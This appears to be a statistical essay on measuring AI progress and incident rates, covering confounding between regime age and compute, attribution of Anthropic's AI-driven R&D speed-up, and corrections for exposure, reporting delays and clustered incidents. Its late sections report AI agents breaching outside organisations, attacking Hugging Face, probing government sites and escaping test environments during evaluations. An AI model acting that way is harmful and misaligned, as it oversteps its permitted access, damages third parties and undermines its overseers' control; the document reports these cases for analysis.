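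To separate these explanations, researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths. For example, they could score an agent on the first 30 minutes of a task, then the first hour, then the first two hours. They could also add errors at different points to see whether agents recover or whether one mistake makes the next more likely.

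## Drifting conditions that look like an effect of age

Conditions that change over time can push a measured hazard, or the pace of progress, up or down, whereas hidden differences between cases can only push a measured hazard down. For AI capabilities, the main changing conditions are training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model), spending on reinforcement learning, the number of researchers, and the share of research work that AI does. All four have probably grown since the reasoning regime began in September 2024, so an analyst can easily mistake the effect of one of them for an effect of the regime's age.

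### Age and compute in the same regression

Suppose an analyst wants to separate the effect of age from the effect of compute and fits

$$\text{score} = a + bA + c\ln C + \text{error},$$

where $A$ is regime age in years and $C$ is training compute. If compute grows at a steady rate $g$, then $C = C_0e^{gA}$ and $\ln C = \ln C_0 + gA$. Substituting this gives

$$\text{score} = (a + c\ln C_0) + (b + cg)A + \text{error}.$$

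Age and log compute are now collinear (one is an exact linear function of the other), so the data determine only the sum $b + cg$. Globaia, an online dashboard of AI trends, puts the growth of compute at about fivefold a year. ECI scores rose by 14.2 points a year across the 13 record-setting reasoning models. Age could account for all of that gain, or age could have no effect and each doubling of compute could add 6.1 points. Every mixture in between fits equally well, and adding more models from the same trend doesn't separate the two effects.

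Real conditions never grow perfectly steadily, so the collinearity is usually approximate. It then multiplies the standard error of each effect by $1/\sqrt{1-R^2}$, where $R^2$ is the share of one variable's variance that the other explains. For example, Anthropic rates each month how much of its AI research its Claude models lead, and Globaia gives the shares from March to August 2026 as 1%, 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26%. The $R^2$ between these shares and the month is 0.975, so a regression on both would have standard errors 6.3 times as large as if the two were unrelated. Offsetting that increase would take about 40 times as much data.

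Outsiders can often only estimate how much compute a model used, and errors in those estimates cause a further problem. Once the analyst allows for steady growth in compute, the regression can estimate compute's effect only from how far each model lies from the trend. If half the variance in those distances is estimation error, the regression halves the estimated effect of compute and attributes the rest to age. Age would then seem to add 7.1 points a year even if compute were responsible for all 14.2.

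Steady growth in compute produces a straight line, so it can't explain a changing pace, but the growth rate of compute may itself change. If each doubling of compute adds 6.1 points, age has no effect, and compute growth quickened from fourfold to sixfold a year between September 2024 and June 2026, the pace would have risen from 12.2 to 15.8 points a year. The squared-age regression on the 13 records estimated a rise from 11.8 to 16.4, so a moderate change in compute growth could account for most of that rise.

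### A rising hazard without ageing

The same problem affects the hazard of a regime ending. More compute lets developers try more new methods, which could make it more likely that one of them displaces the current method. Suppose the hazard depends only on compute:

$$h(t) = h_0\,C(t)^{\beta} = h_0\,C_0^{\beta}\,e^{\beta g t}.$$

This is the exponential-linear hazard that Diebold and colleagues fitted to business cycles, here with a slope of $\beta g$. An analyst who fitted it to enough regimes would report positive duration dependence. If $\beta = 0.5$ and compute grows fivefold a year, the hazard multiplies by $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24, every year.

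The table compares this with a hazard that actually depends on age, for a regime that starts now and one that starts two years later.

| Age (years) | Compute drives the hazard: first regime | Compute drives the hazard: later regime | Age drives the hazard: either regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

The first regime has the same hazard whether compute or age drives it, so no test on that regime could tell the two explanations apart. The later regime has a 50% chance of ending within 7 months if compute drives the hazard, but within 20 months if age does.

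With enough spells that start on different dates, the analyst can include both age and the drifting covariate $x$ in the hazard. The log-likelihood becomes

$$\ln L = \sum_i \left[\delta_i \ln h\big(t_i, x_i(t_i)\big) - \int_0^{t_i} h\big(u, x_i(u)\big)\,du\right],$$

where $\delta_i$ is again 1 for a completed spell. In practice the analyst cuts each spell into months and gives every month its own value of compute. It's tempting to use one value per spell instead, such as the average over its life, but this creates a spurious effect. When compute is growing, long spells have higher averages simply because they lasted longer, and compute will seem to keep regimes alive.

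### When adjusting for a condition removes a real effect

Adjusting for every condition that drifts can also hide a real effect of age. Suppose that a regime's models improve as it ages, which raises AI's share of the research by 20 percentage points a year, and that every 10 percentage points add 2 points a year to the pace of progress. The pace then rises by 4 points a year with each year of age. An analyst who adds AI's share to the regression compares older and younger periods with the same AI share, and will find that age has no effect. A forecast of constant pace based on this result would be 4 points a year too low after twelve months.

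Statisticians call this kind of variable a mediator, because age acts through it. Adjusting for a mediator leaves only the direct effect of age, but a forecaster usually needs the total effect. If investors would have paid for the same compute whichever method prevailed, compute is not a mediator, and the analyst should adjust for it.

Compute is probably partly a drifting outside condition and partly a result of the regime itself. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue means more money for compute, and revenue depends on how well the regime's models work. He calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and eightfold (annualised) in 2026.

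Even that acceleration need not mean that any company sped up. Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the combined growth rate moves towards tenfold. The variance of the companies' growth rates (in logarithms, weighted by revenue) therefore raises the combined rate over time, whereas hidden differences between cases lower a combined hazard through the variance of their hazards.

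### What changed as the reasoning regime grew older

#### Training compute

Globaia's figure of fivefold growth a year is fairly rough. The dashboard also gives a doubling time of nine months, which is only 2.5-fold growth a year, but it reports 10,000-fold growth since 2020, which is closer to fivefold a year.

Part of the growth in training compute may soon stop. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months are probably uneconomic, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. On current trends, training runs will reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing replaces the lost growth, compute would grow 3.6-fold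 a year instead of fivefold. At 6.1 points per doubling of compute, annual progress would fall by about 3 points. This would happen when the reasoning regime was between two and three years old, so the slowdown would look like an effect of the regime's age.

Training compute is a poor explanation for the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR's evaluators say in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they are confident faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If compute were the only driver, doubling the pace of progress would require compute growth to rise from fivefold to 25-fold a year, which would be hard to miss in the company's own records.

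#### Reinforcement learning from a low base

Epoch AI points out that within the same few months of 2024, developers used more reinforcement learning and devoted more compute to running their models, and the models began to produce reasoning steps. The date of the break therefore can't show which of these changes mattered.

Reinforcement learning matters most to the argument that the post-2024 pace is temporary. When a method takes up very little of the budget, a developer can multiply the spending on it without noticeably raising the total cost. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total training cost by roughly a million, which nobody could afford.

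In an invented example, spending on reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the training budget and grows tenfold every six months, while the total budget grows fivefold a year. Reinforcement learning's share of the budget reaches 4.5% after six months, 20% after a year, and 89% after 18 months. From then on, spending on it can hardly grow faster than the budget, so that spending's growth falls from a hundredfold to about fivefold a year. If scores rise with the logarithm of this spending, the yearly gain in scores from reinforcement learning falls by about two-thirds.

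This slowdown would come from spending, but the slowdown would also be an effect of age if every new method starts small and runs into the same limit. The next regime would then slow down at a similar age, and adjusting for spending would hide the pattern.

The slowdown has not appeared, which is the best reply so far to Ord's argument. The ECI records of September 2026 were close to the straight line through the earlier reasoning models, and Anthropic's progress has sped up. Ord's argument still implies a limit on how much further a developer can raise reinforcement learning's share of the total budget, but not on gains from using reinforcement learning more efficiently or from increasing that budget. His argument would be easier to test if developers published what they spend on reinforcement learning.

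A related worry is that recent gains come from running models for longer, which makes each use more expensive. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes this, and a commenter there suggests comparing how fast the cost per task and time horizons double. If horizons double every four months and the cost per task every six, after a year tasks are eight times as long but cost four times as much, so the cost per hour of human work has halved. If costs doubled faster than horizons, the trend would eventually become too expensive to continue.

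#### Researchers and the AI that assists them

A model by Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses as an example, treats software progress as proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}.$$

Labour includes the work of both people and AI, and researchers use R&D compute to test their ideas. Doubling the research staff with R&D compute fixed would raise the pace of progress by a factor of $2^{0.55}$, or 1.46. Hiring is therefore a serious alternative explanation to regime age, but current staff numbers are much harder to find than benchmark scores.

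Measures of AI's contribution differ greatly:

- Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, by the company's own ratings. "Led" means that it did most of a task and a person approved the result. According to Globaia, these ratings matched those of staff exactly 59% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task agreed only 35% of the time.
- Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, The Indian Express reports. That is twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.
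- Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues reject, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, provided the code is as good and as concise as before.

The survey figure is probably the least reliable. In Greenblatt's model, 12 times the labour with no extra R&D compute would raise the pace 3.9-fold, well above METR's estimate of roughly twofold. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* adds that employees may use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise skip, which makes them feel more productive than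 they are.

All these measures have risen as the regime has aged, and none of them shows what the pace would have been without AI.

### Whether AI alone has doubled Anthropic's pace

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. The test is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, so Anthropic has to distinguish that from a doubling caused by hiring or more compute, which would not count.

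In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, but agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. When the October assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying in a comment quoted by thezvi that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

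The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. METR's estimate of 1.9 times for Anthropic's benchmark scores has a wide interval, and its 80% figure for AI's share is a guess. If $R$ is the total acceleration and $s$ is AI's share of its logarithm, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of $R^s$.

| AI's share of the acceleration | Acceleration from AI alone | 95% interval |
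|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.3 |
| 45% | 1.3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

(The intervals treat AI's share as known, so they are too narrow.)

At 80%, the interval includes the threshold of two, so the data are compatible with either answer, but at 45% the whole interval is below it. The outcome depends at least as much on attribution as on the measured pace.

#### Does extra compute count as an effect of AI?

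Tadepalli argues that AI's share is below 50%. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to expand its R&D compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in R&D compute.

If labour and R&D compute both double, the pace of progress also doubles in Greenblatt's model. Measured in logarithms, labour accounts for 55% of that acceleration. If hiring supplied a fifth of the extra labour, on the same log measure, and AI supplied the rest, AI would account for 44% of the acceleration.

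But even in this example there is no single correct share, because when causes multiply each other, each one's share depends on the order in which the analyst adds them. Doubling labour alone would raise the pace from 1 to 1.46, which is 46% of the total increase. Removing the extra labour after both have doubled would lower the pace from 2 to 1.37, a drop equal to 63% of that increase.

Tadepalli's argument also makes R&D compute a mediator, because Anthropic expands it in response to AI. AI should get credit for that extra compute if the question is how fast Anthropic would be progressing without AI, but not if the question is what AI could achieve with a fixed amount of compute. The first question seems closer to the purpose of an early warning threshold. The second is the useful one for a regulator considering the limits on R&D compute that Tadepalli favours. So METR's 80% and Tadepalli's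 figure of less than half could both be roughly right.

#### Has the cause changed over time?

METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it said that the gains it could identify came from human research.

This is hard to reconcile with a single jump to a constant pace. If the pace had already doubled in late 2025 mainly for reasons other than AI, and AI now accounts for most of the doubling, then either the other causes faded as AI's contribution grew, or the total acceleration should now be well above its late-2025 level. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, and says it may therefore be underestimating the acceleration.

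Forecasts depend heavily on whether progress has settled at a faster pace or keeps accelerating as the regime ages. Globaia reports that if the pace stays at twice its old level, 2027 will bring two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. If each gain speeds up the next, so that the effect of age continues, the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years' worth.

Outsiders can do little to check the attribution because of Anthropic's redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy. Even METR, which saw most of the internal data it asked for, found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

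### Evidence that could separate the explanations

#### Laboratories on different paths

If a cause reached different companies at different times, their trends should change at different times too. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If the reasoning regime had doubled the pace at both companies and AI assistance had then doubled it again, progress would now be about four times as fast as before 2024. But each company's pace has roughly doubled only once, so nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI did.

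The timing is a slight problem for this idea. Anthropic released its first reasoning model only about five months after OpenAI's, but its trend changed at least a year later than OpenAI's. The explanation works only if Anthropic expanded reinforcement learning long after adopting it. The company's spending records could show whether it did.

If AI research assistants caused Anthropic's acceleration and OpenAI had equally good ones, OpenAI should have sped up again in late 2025. On Epoch AI's public scores, OpenAI gained about 17 points a year from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to GPT-6 Astra. Before that, it gained about 13 points a year if the count starts with o1-mini, or 9.5 if it starts with o1. The second acceleration is therefore 1.3-fold or 1.8-fold, and the smaller figure fits nostalgebraist's account better. OpenAI's internal scores, dated by when training ended, would be a much better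 test.

#### Regimes with different starting dates

With several regimes, an analyst could compare young and old ones on the same date, but their starting dates would also differ, and these may have an effect of their own, for instance because later methods are better. The calendar date is always the starting date plus the age, so adding one point a year to the effects of both age and starting date, and subtracting one from the effect of the calendar date, leaves every prediction unchanged. The analyst must either assume that one of the three has no steady effect or replace the calendar date with direct measurements of conditions such as compute. Bends and jumps are easier to attribute than steady trends, because they don't cancel out.

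#### Shocks to compute

A regime's age increases steadily, so a sudden change in conditions can reveal an effect that age could not have produced. Training runs are expected to stop getting longer, which would be a mild example of such a change. METR's time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024. If their logarithmic growth rate is proportional to that of compute, a fall in compute growth from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year would lengthen the doubling time to about 112 days. Halving compute's logarithmic growth rate, to 2.2-fold a year, would lengthen it to 178 days.

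A large shock would be more informative than a small one, because the scatter in the scores could easily hide a drop of 3 points a year. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow its pace. If companies slowed down by capping compute while researchers kept their AI tools, the size of the slowdown would show how much compute matters. The evidence would be weaker if the companies also moved researchers to safety work, as they might well do.

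#### Measuring time in compute

An analyst can measure how much capability rises per doubling of compute instead of per month. If compute grows steadily, this only changes the units, and any test for a trend gives the same result. Measuring per doubling becomes useful when compute growth speeds up or slows down.

For compute alone to explain why time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, it would have had to grow about 35-fold a year. This estimate uses the ratio from the full series since 2019. Time horizons doubled about every 197 days over that period, and compute growing fivefold a year doubles 2.3 times a year, so time horizons doubled 0.8 times per doubling of compute. Total training compute has grown far less than 35-fold a year, but compute for reinforcement learning may have grown that fast.

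Measuring how long a regime has lasted by total compute spent, rather than by the number of doublings, can create a false trend. Suppose that records arrive at a constant rate for two years while compute grows fivefold a year. Developers spend half of the two-year total in the last five months, so about 80% of the records arrive before half the compute has been spent and 20% arrive after. The rate of records per unit of compute appears to drop by a factor of four, even though the rate per year is constant.

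#### An experiment inside a company

A developer could measure the direct effect of AI by giving randomly chosen research projects less access to it for a few months. All the projects would run on the same dates and in a regime of the same age, so neither the date nor the regime's age could explain a difference between them. The developer would have to fix each project's R&D compute in advance, because teams with more access to AI would otherwise request more compute, and the comparison would combine the effects of AI and compute. It would also have to judge the projects by their results, since code volume and self-reported productivity may rise much faster than progress.

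## Incident rates when use and reporting are changing

There are far more AI incidents than ended regimes or frontier records. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three public databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and 6 September 2026. The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC Repository, which both curate incidents directly, supplied 2,872. The other 6,129 came from an OECD monitor that clusters news reports. The number of reports depends on how much people use AI systems and who notices when something goes wrong, as well as on how dangerous the systems are. If it depended only on how dangerous they are, a sample this large could reveal quite small effects of regime age.

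The expected number of reported incidents in month $t$ is

$$\mu_t = r_t \times E_t \times p_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the risk per use, $E_t$ is the exposure and $p_t$ is the probability that an incident enters the data. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, make the same division and warn that raw counts mix the three together. The invented figures below show why this matters.

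| | Incidents per million runs | Runs (millions) | Share reported | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 5 | 10% | 10 |
| Later year: systems more dangerous | 80 | 5 | 10% | 40 |
| Later year: more use | 20 | 20 | 10% | 40 |
| Later year: more reporting | 20 | 5 | 40% | 40 |
| Later year: safer systems, more use and reporting | 10 | 20 | 20% | 40 |

Reports quadruple in every later year, even in the last row, where each run is half as dangerous as before. All four explanations predict the same count, so no test on the counts can distinguish between them, however many incidents the databases collect.

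Under-reporting distorts a trend in incident rates only if the share of incidents reported changes. A database that always records 10% of incidents gives a rate ten times too low, but the rate still rises and falls at the right times.

### Putting exposure into the regression

If the analyst knows the exposure, the standard method is a regression for counts:

$$\ln \mu_t = \ln E_t + \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_t.$$

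$A_t$ is regime age in years, and the constant-rate null is $\beta_1 = 0$. The term $\ln E_t$ is an offset, so the analyst fixes its coefficient at 1 instead of estimating it. This assumes that doubling use doubles incidents if nothing else changes. Reports per unit of use then change by a factor of $e^{\beta_1}$ a year.

Estimating the coefficient of $\ln E_t$ would bring back the problem that compute caused in the regressions on capability scores, because use grows along with age and the data could hardly separate the two. Fixing it avoids this, but every error in the exposure figures then ends up in the estimated effect of age. Suppose that the logarithm of the true risk changes by $b$ a year, that of the reporting probability by $g_p$, and that measured exposure outgrows true exposure by $g_m$. The regression estimates

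$$\beta_1 = b + g_p - g_m.$$

For example, each year the risk per use might fall by 30%, the share of incidents reported might double, and use might quadruple while the analyst's measure of it only triples. Measured risk per use would then be multiplied each year by $0.7 \times 2 \times 4/3$, or about 1.87. The analyst would conclude that the systems become 87% more dangerous with each year of age, when they become 30% safer.

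### What counts as one incident

Databases receive reports, and someone has to decide which ones describe the same incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 3,805 AIID reports that human editors had matched to 815 incidents, an average of 4.7 reports per incident. Counting reports instead of incidents would largely measure publicity. The AIID's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), notes that more heavily reported incidents are typically more damaging or more sensational.

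Incidents don't have natural boundaries, so editors must decide what counts as one. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could record one incident or one per family, and it is unclear when the algorithm came into use. Crashes involving the same vehicle model often get separate entries, but a chatbot can repeat one error to thousands of people. The database's editors proposed calling such repeats "variants" of a known incident. If editors begin to file repeats as variants, the incident count will fall even if the number of harms stays the same. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists as unsolved whether to count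 a recurring failure once or many times.

Counting cases instead of entries can change the result by orders of magnitude. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. Three of the twelve were reports of safety tests. The 2024 entries described one case each, but the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total, because a few summarised harm to large numbers of users. The number of recorded cases therefore rose at least 5,000-fold. Neither the sixfold nor the 5,000-fold increase measures how the risk per conversation changed.

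Incident dates are also uncertain. Allmendinger and colleagues count a harmful event or continuing episode, along with any later lawsuits and investigations, as one incident. In the part of their data matched to company filings, they dated 1,036 incidents by when the harm began. For the other 865, they had to use the date in the database, which may be much later. A test for regime age that mixes the two kinds of date will place some incidents at the wrong age, and if one kind becomes more common over time, these errors will produce a false trend.

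Companies reported only 33 of those 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their own filings, so the databases depend mostly on journalists, whose interest in AI has changed over time.

An analyst can sometimes estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two lists. If one list has 100 incidents, another has 60, and 30 appear on both, the second list includes 30% of the first list's incidents. If it also includes about 30% of all incidents, this suggests a total of about 60/0.3, or 200. Repeating the calculation each year would show whether reporting had improved. But the method assumes that the lists are independent. Two databases that draw on the same newspapers tend to miss the same incidents, in which case the true total would be higher than the estimate.

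### Self-driving cars

California's records on autonomous vehicles provide a rare check on media-based incident counts. Companies that test these vehicles on the state's public roads must report collisions within ten days and must also report how many miles the vehicles drive themselves. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to examine how much the AIID alone can reveal.

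Their approach comes from disease surveillance. They correct incident counts for reporting delays, divide them by exposure where they can, and adjust for media attention. Then they sort each month into one of six phases by the level and direction of the risk. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" and two "endemic" phases to "rare and mitigated".

The AIID contained 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. That is 128 months, of which 57% had no incident and none had more than four. The correlation between the monthly AIID counts and the mandatory collision reports was only 0.123. Allowing for a delay of two months raised it to 0.199, which is still not significant. (Abraham and colleagues give the overlap between the two series as 85 months, although the dates they state, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74.)

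Part of this mismatch is unavoidable with such small numbers. Suppose collisions average 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and a database has a constant 6% probability of recording each one. Its monthly counts would still have a correlation of less than 0.4 with the true counts. The observed correlation is lower than that, with a 95% interval of about −0.09 to 0.33, so small numbers probably don't explain the whole mismatch.

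The two sources also disagree about phases. They put the same month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, and chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} = 0.062.$$

This value is low partly because the AIID had no incident in 46 of the 85 months, which puts those months in a phase that the mandatory reports never produce. In the other 39 months, the sources agreed 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance. That is slightly better, but far too weak to support a test of how risk changes.

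#### Incidents per mile

Mileage data cover the 48 months from December 2020 to November 2024. In that time the vehicles drove 23.4 million miles and the AIID recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. A straight line fitted to the monthly rates falls by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, which would roughly halve the rate in four years, but the decline is not statistically significant (p = 0.274). Abraham and colleagues suggest that growth in driving, rather than rising risk, explains the number of incidents.

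That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The p-value implies a 95% interval that runs from incidents almost disappearing to incidents rising by about 70%. With 39 incidents, a trend test would often miss even a fourfold change. Also, the miles were all driven in California, but some of the incidents happened elsewhere. If companies expanded into other states, incidents per Californian mile would rise even if the cars were as safe as before.

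The estimated trend also depends on the method of analysis and on how incidents are dated. A regression on all 128 months that leaves out mileage finds that incidents increase by 44% every 37 months (p = 0.007). Elsewhere, Abraham and colleagues call the count flat because a straight line rises by only 0.006 incidents a month (p = 0.775). But over 128 months, that slope would add almost 0.8 to a monthly average of about 0.6. When they counted incidents by report date instead of incident date, the trend was downward.

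They propose having experts interpret the data. From the AIID entries, they identify Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022, and its withdrawal after an accident in October 2023 as the moments when overall risk changed. They assume that developers seldom make their cars more dangerous, so incidents depend mainly on miles driven. A regulator might reasonably accept that assumption, but it can't be built into a test for an effect of age, because the test is meant to find out whether cars become safer or more dangerous.

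### Deepfakes

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make. For the 296 deepfake incidents that the AIID recorded between March 2017 and September 2025, Abraham and colleagues therefore built a substitute from GitHub, a site where programmers share software. They added up the stars, a kind of bookmark, that users had given to eight deepfake tools, and let each star lose half its weight every 24 months. The result served as the offset in

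$$\ln \mu_t = \ln E_t + \alpha + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 t^2 + \beta_3 M_t,$$

where $M_t$ is the volume of Google searches for "deepfake". They then looked for breaks in the difference between the actual and predicted counts, on a logarithmic scale. The main break came in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and the adjusted risk stayed higher on average for the remaining 43 months.

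The direction of this shift stayed the same when they changed the settings, but the date moved. The break fell in February 2022 with half-lives of 6 and 12 months, and in September 2021 when they re-estimated the model with the original 24 months as part of the same check. The regression already includes time and its square, so a break marks a departure from a smooth curve, not a change in the level of risk. They also chose a setting for the scatter of the counts that fitted worse than an alternative, because the alternative left too little variation for the break search. The coefficient on squared time is more direct evidence of acceleration, and its p-value is 0.055.

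Stars are a weak measure of exposure because they reflect programmers' interest, reveal little about how often anyone uses the tools, and exclude commercial services. In a version of the analysis with more breaks, the last eight months averaged 13.2 incidents a month, the most in the series, yet the adjusted risk was back near its historical average because the number of stars had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or stars had simply grown faster than incidents. Trying different half-lives can't settle this, since every version uses the same eight tools.

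Adjusting for searches is also risky. A one-standard-deviation increase in search volume is associated with 88% more incidents (p = 0.121), perhaps because people who are thinking about deepfakes notice and report more of them. But shocking incidents also make people search, so adjusting for searches may remove part of a real rise in incidents.

Forecasts from the corrected counts depend heavily on the choice of model. Abraham and colleagues fitted three standard models to the counts, and the models projected 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year.

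### Why the latest months look safer

Some recent incidents are missing from any database because their reports have not arrived yet. In the vehicle data, reports arrived an average of 170 days after the incident. The curve Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays implies a median of only 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of that average.

Suppose that incidents happen at a constant 10 a month and their delays follow this curve. When the data end, they include 4.4 incidents from the most recent month, 6.4 from the month before and 7.2 from the month before that. They include only 8.8 from a month a year earlier. A test for regime age would wrongly indicate that the systems had recently become safer.

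If $F(d)$ is the share of reports that arrive within $d$ days, the analyst can divide each recent month's count by the share that should have arrived by now. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues multiplied the latest month's count by up to five. A factor of five turns one incident into five but leaves a month with none at zero. It's better to keep the counts unadjusted and add $\ln F$ to the regression's offset, which lowers the predicted counts for recent months and gives those months less weight. Dropping the last few months is cruder but often good enough.

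Both corrections assume that delays remain stable. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 often took years to enter the record, but the median delay for those after 2021 was one day. Applying the old delays to new incidents would inflate the estimates for the latest months and create a false rise.

Delays in disclosing and attributing agent incidents varied widely in 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). A count at the end of June would have left these breaches out. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, took only three days to disclose the attack it suffered on 11–13 July. But according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not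 discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Until then, the attack would have looked like ordinary cybercrime.

There may be more cases than these disclosures suggest. A November announcement by California's governor, reproduced in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

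### Incidents that share a cause

The three breaches at Anthropic were not independent events, because they all arose from misconfigured evaluations. The dependence is even clearer in the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 700 agents took part, but they were all in one evaluation, so counting them as 700 incidents would be a mistake.

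If causes arise independently and a cause produces $N$ incidents, the variance of the total count is

$$\text{mean} \times \frac{E[N^2]}{E[N]}$$

instead of just the mean. When every cause produces three incidents, the variance triples and standard errors grow by a factor of $\sqrt3$, or 1.73.

Small counts are more uncertain than this formula suggests. With three independent breaches, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of breaches is 0.6 to 8.8. If one fault produced all three, the analyst has seen only one event, and the interval widens to 0.08 to 16.7.

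Evidence of a trend is also weaker when incidents share causes. Suppose a company has 3 breaches in the first half of a period and 12 in the second, with equal exposure. If the breaches are independent, the p-value for a change in the rate is 0.035. If each cause produced three breaches, there was one cause in the first half and four in the second, and the p-value is 0.38.

In their public-health study, Abraham and colleagues found that the variance was 12 to 14 times the mean when they counted by report, but 1.2 times the mean when they counted vehicle incidents by the date each one happened. An analyst who treated the reports as independent would get standard errors about three and a half times too small.

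Negative binomial regression allows monthly incident counts to vary more than a Poisson model does, but it still treats different months as independent. They may not be, since a single misconfigured evaluation can cause breaches in April, May and June. If the disclosures are detailed enough, the analyst should therefore group incidents by cause and count or resample the groups rather than individual incidents.

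Disclosures can cluster even when incidents don't. Anthropic's announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face made its attack public. If news of one breach leads other companies to search their logs, several old incidents will surface at once.

### Pauses after incidents

Incidents also change later exposure. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, Axios, 2026). Anthropic responded by halting external cyber evaluations and suspending higher-risk training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic, 2026). In September, OpenAI paused again, stopping the training of its latest models (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, Associated Press, 2026).

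A hypothetical laboratory does 100,000 agent runs a week, with a constant risk of 0.2 incidents per 100,000 runs. After each incident, it cuts back to 10,000 runs a week for two weeks. The weekly hazard is therefore 0.02 during those two weeks and 0.2 afterwards. Although the hazard per run is constant, an analyst who measures time in weeks would find that the hazard rises tenfold with the time since the last incident, as if people had become careful after the incident and then relaxed.

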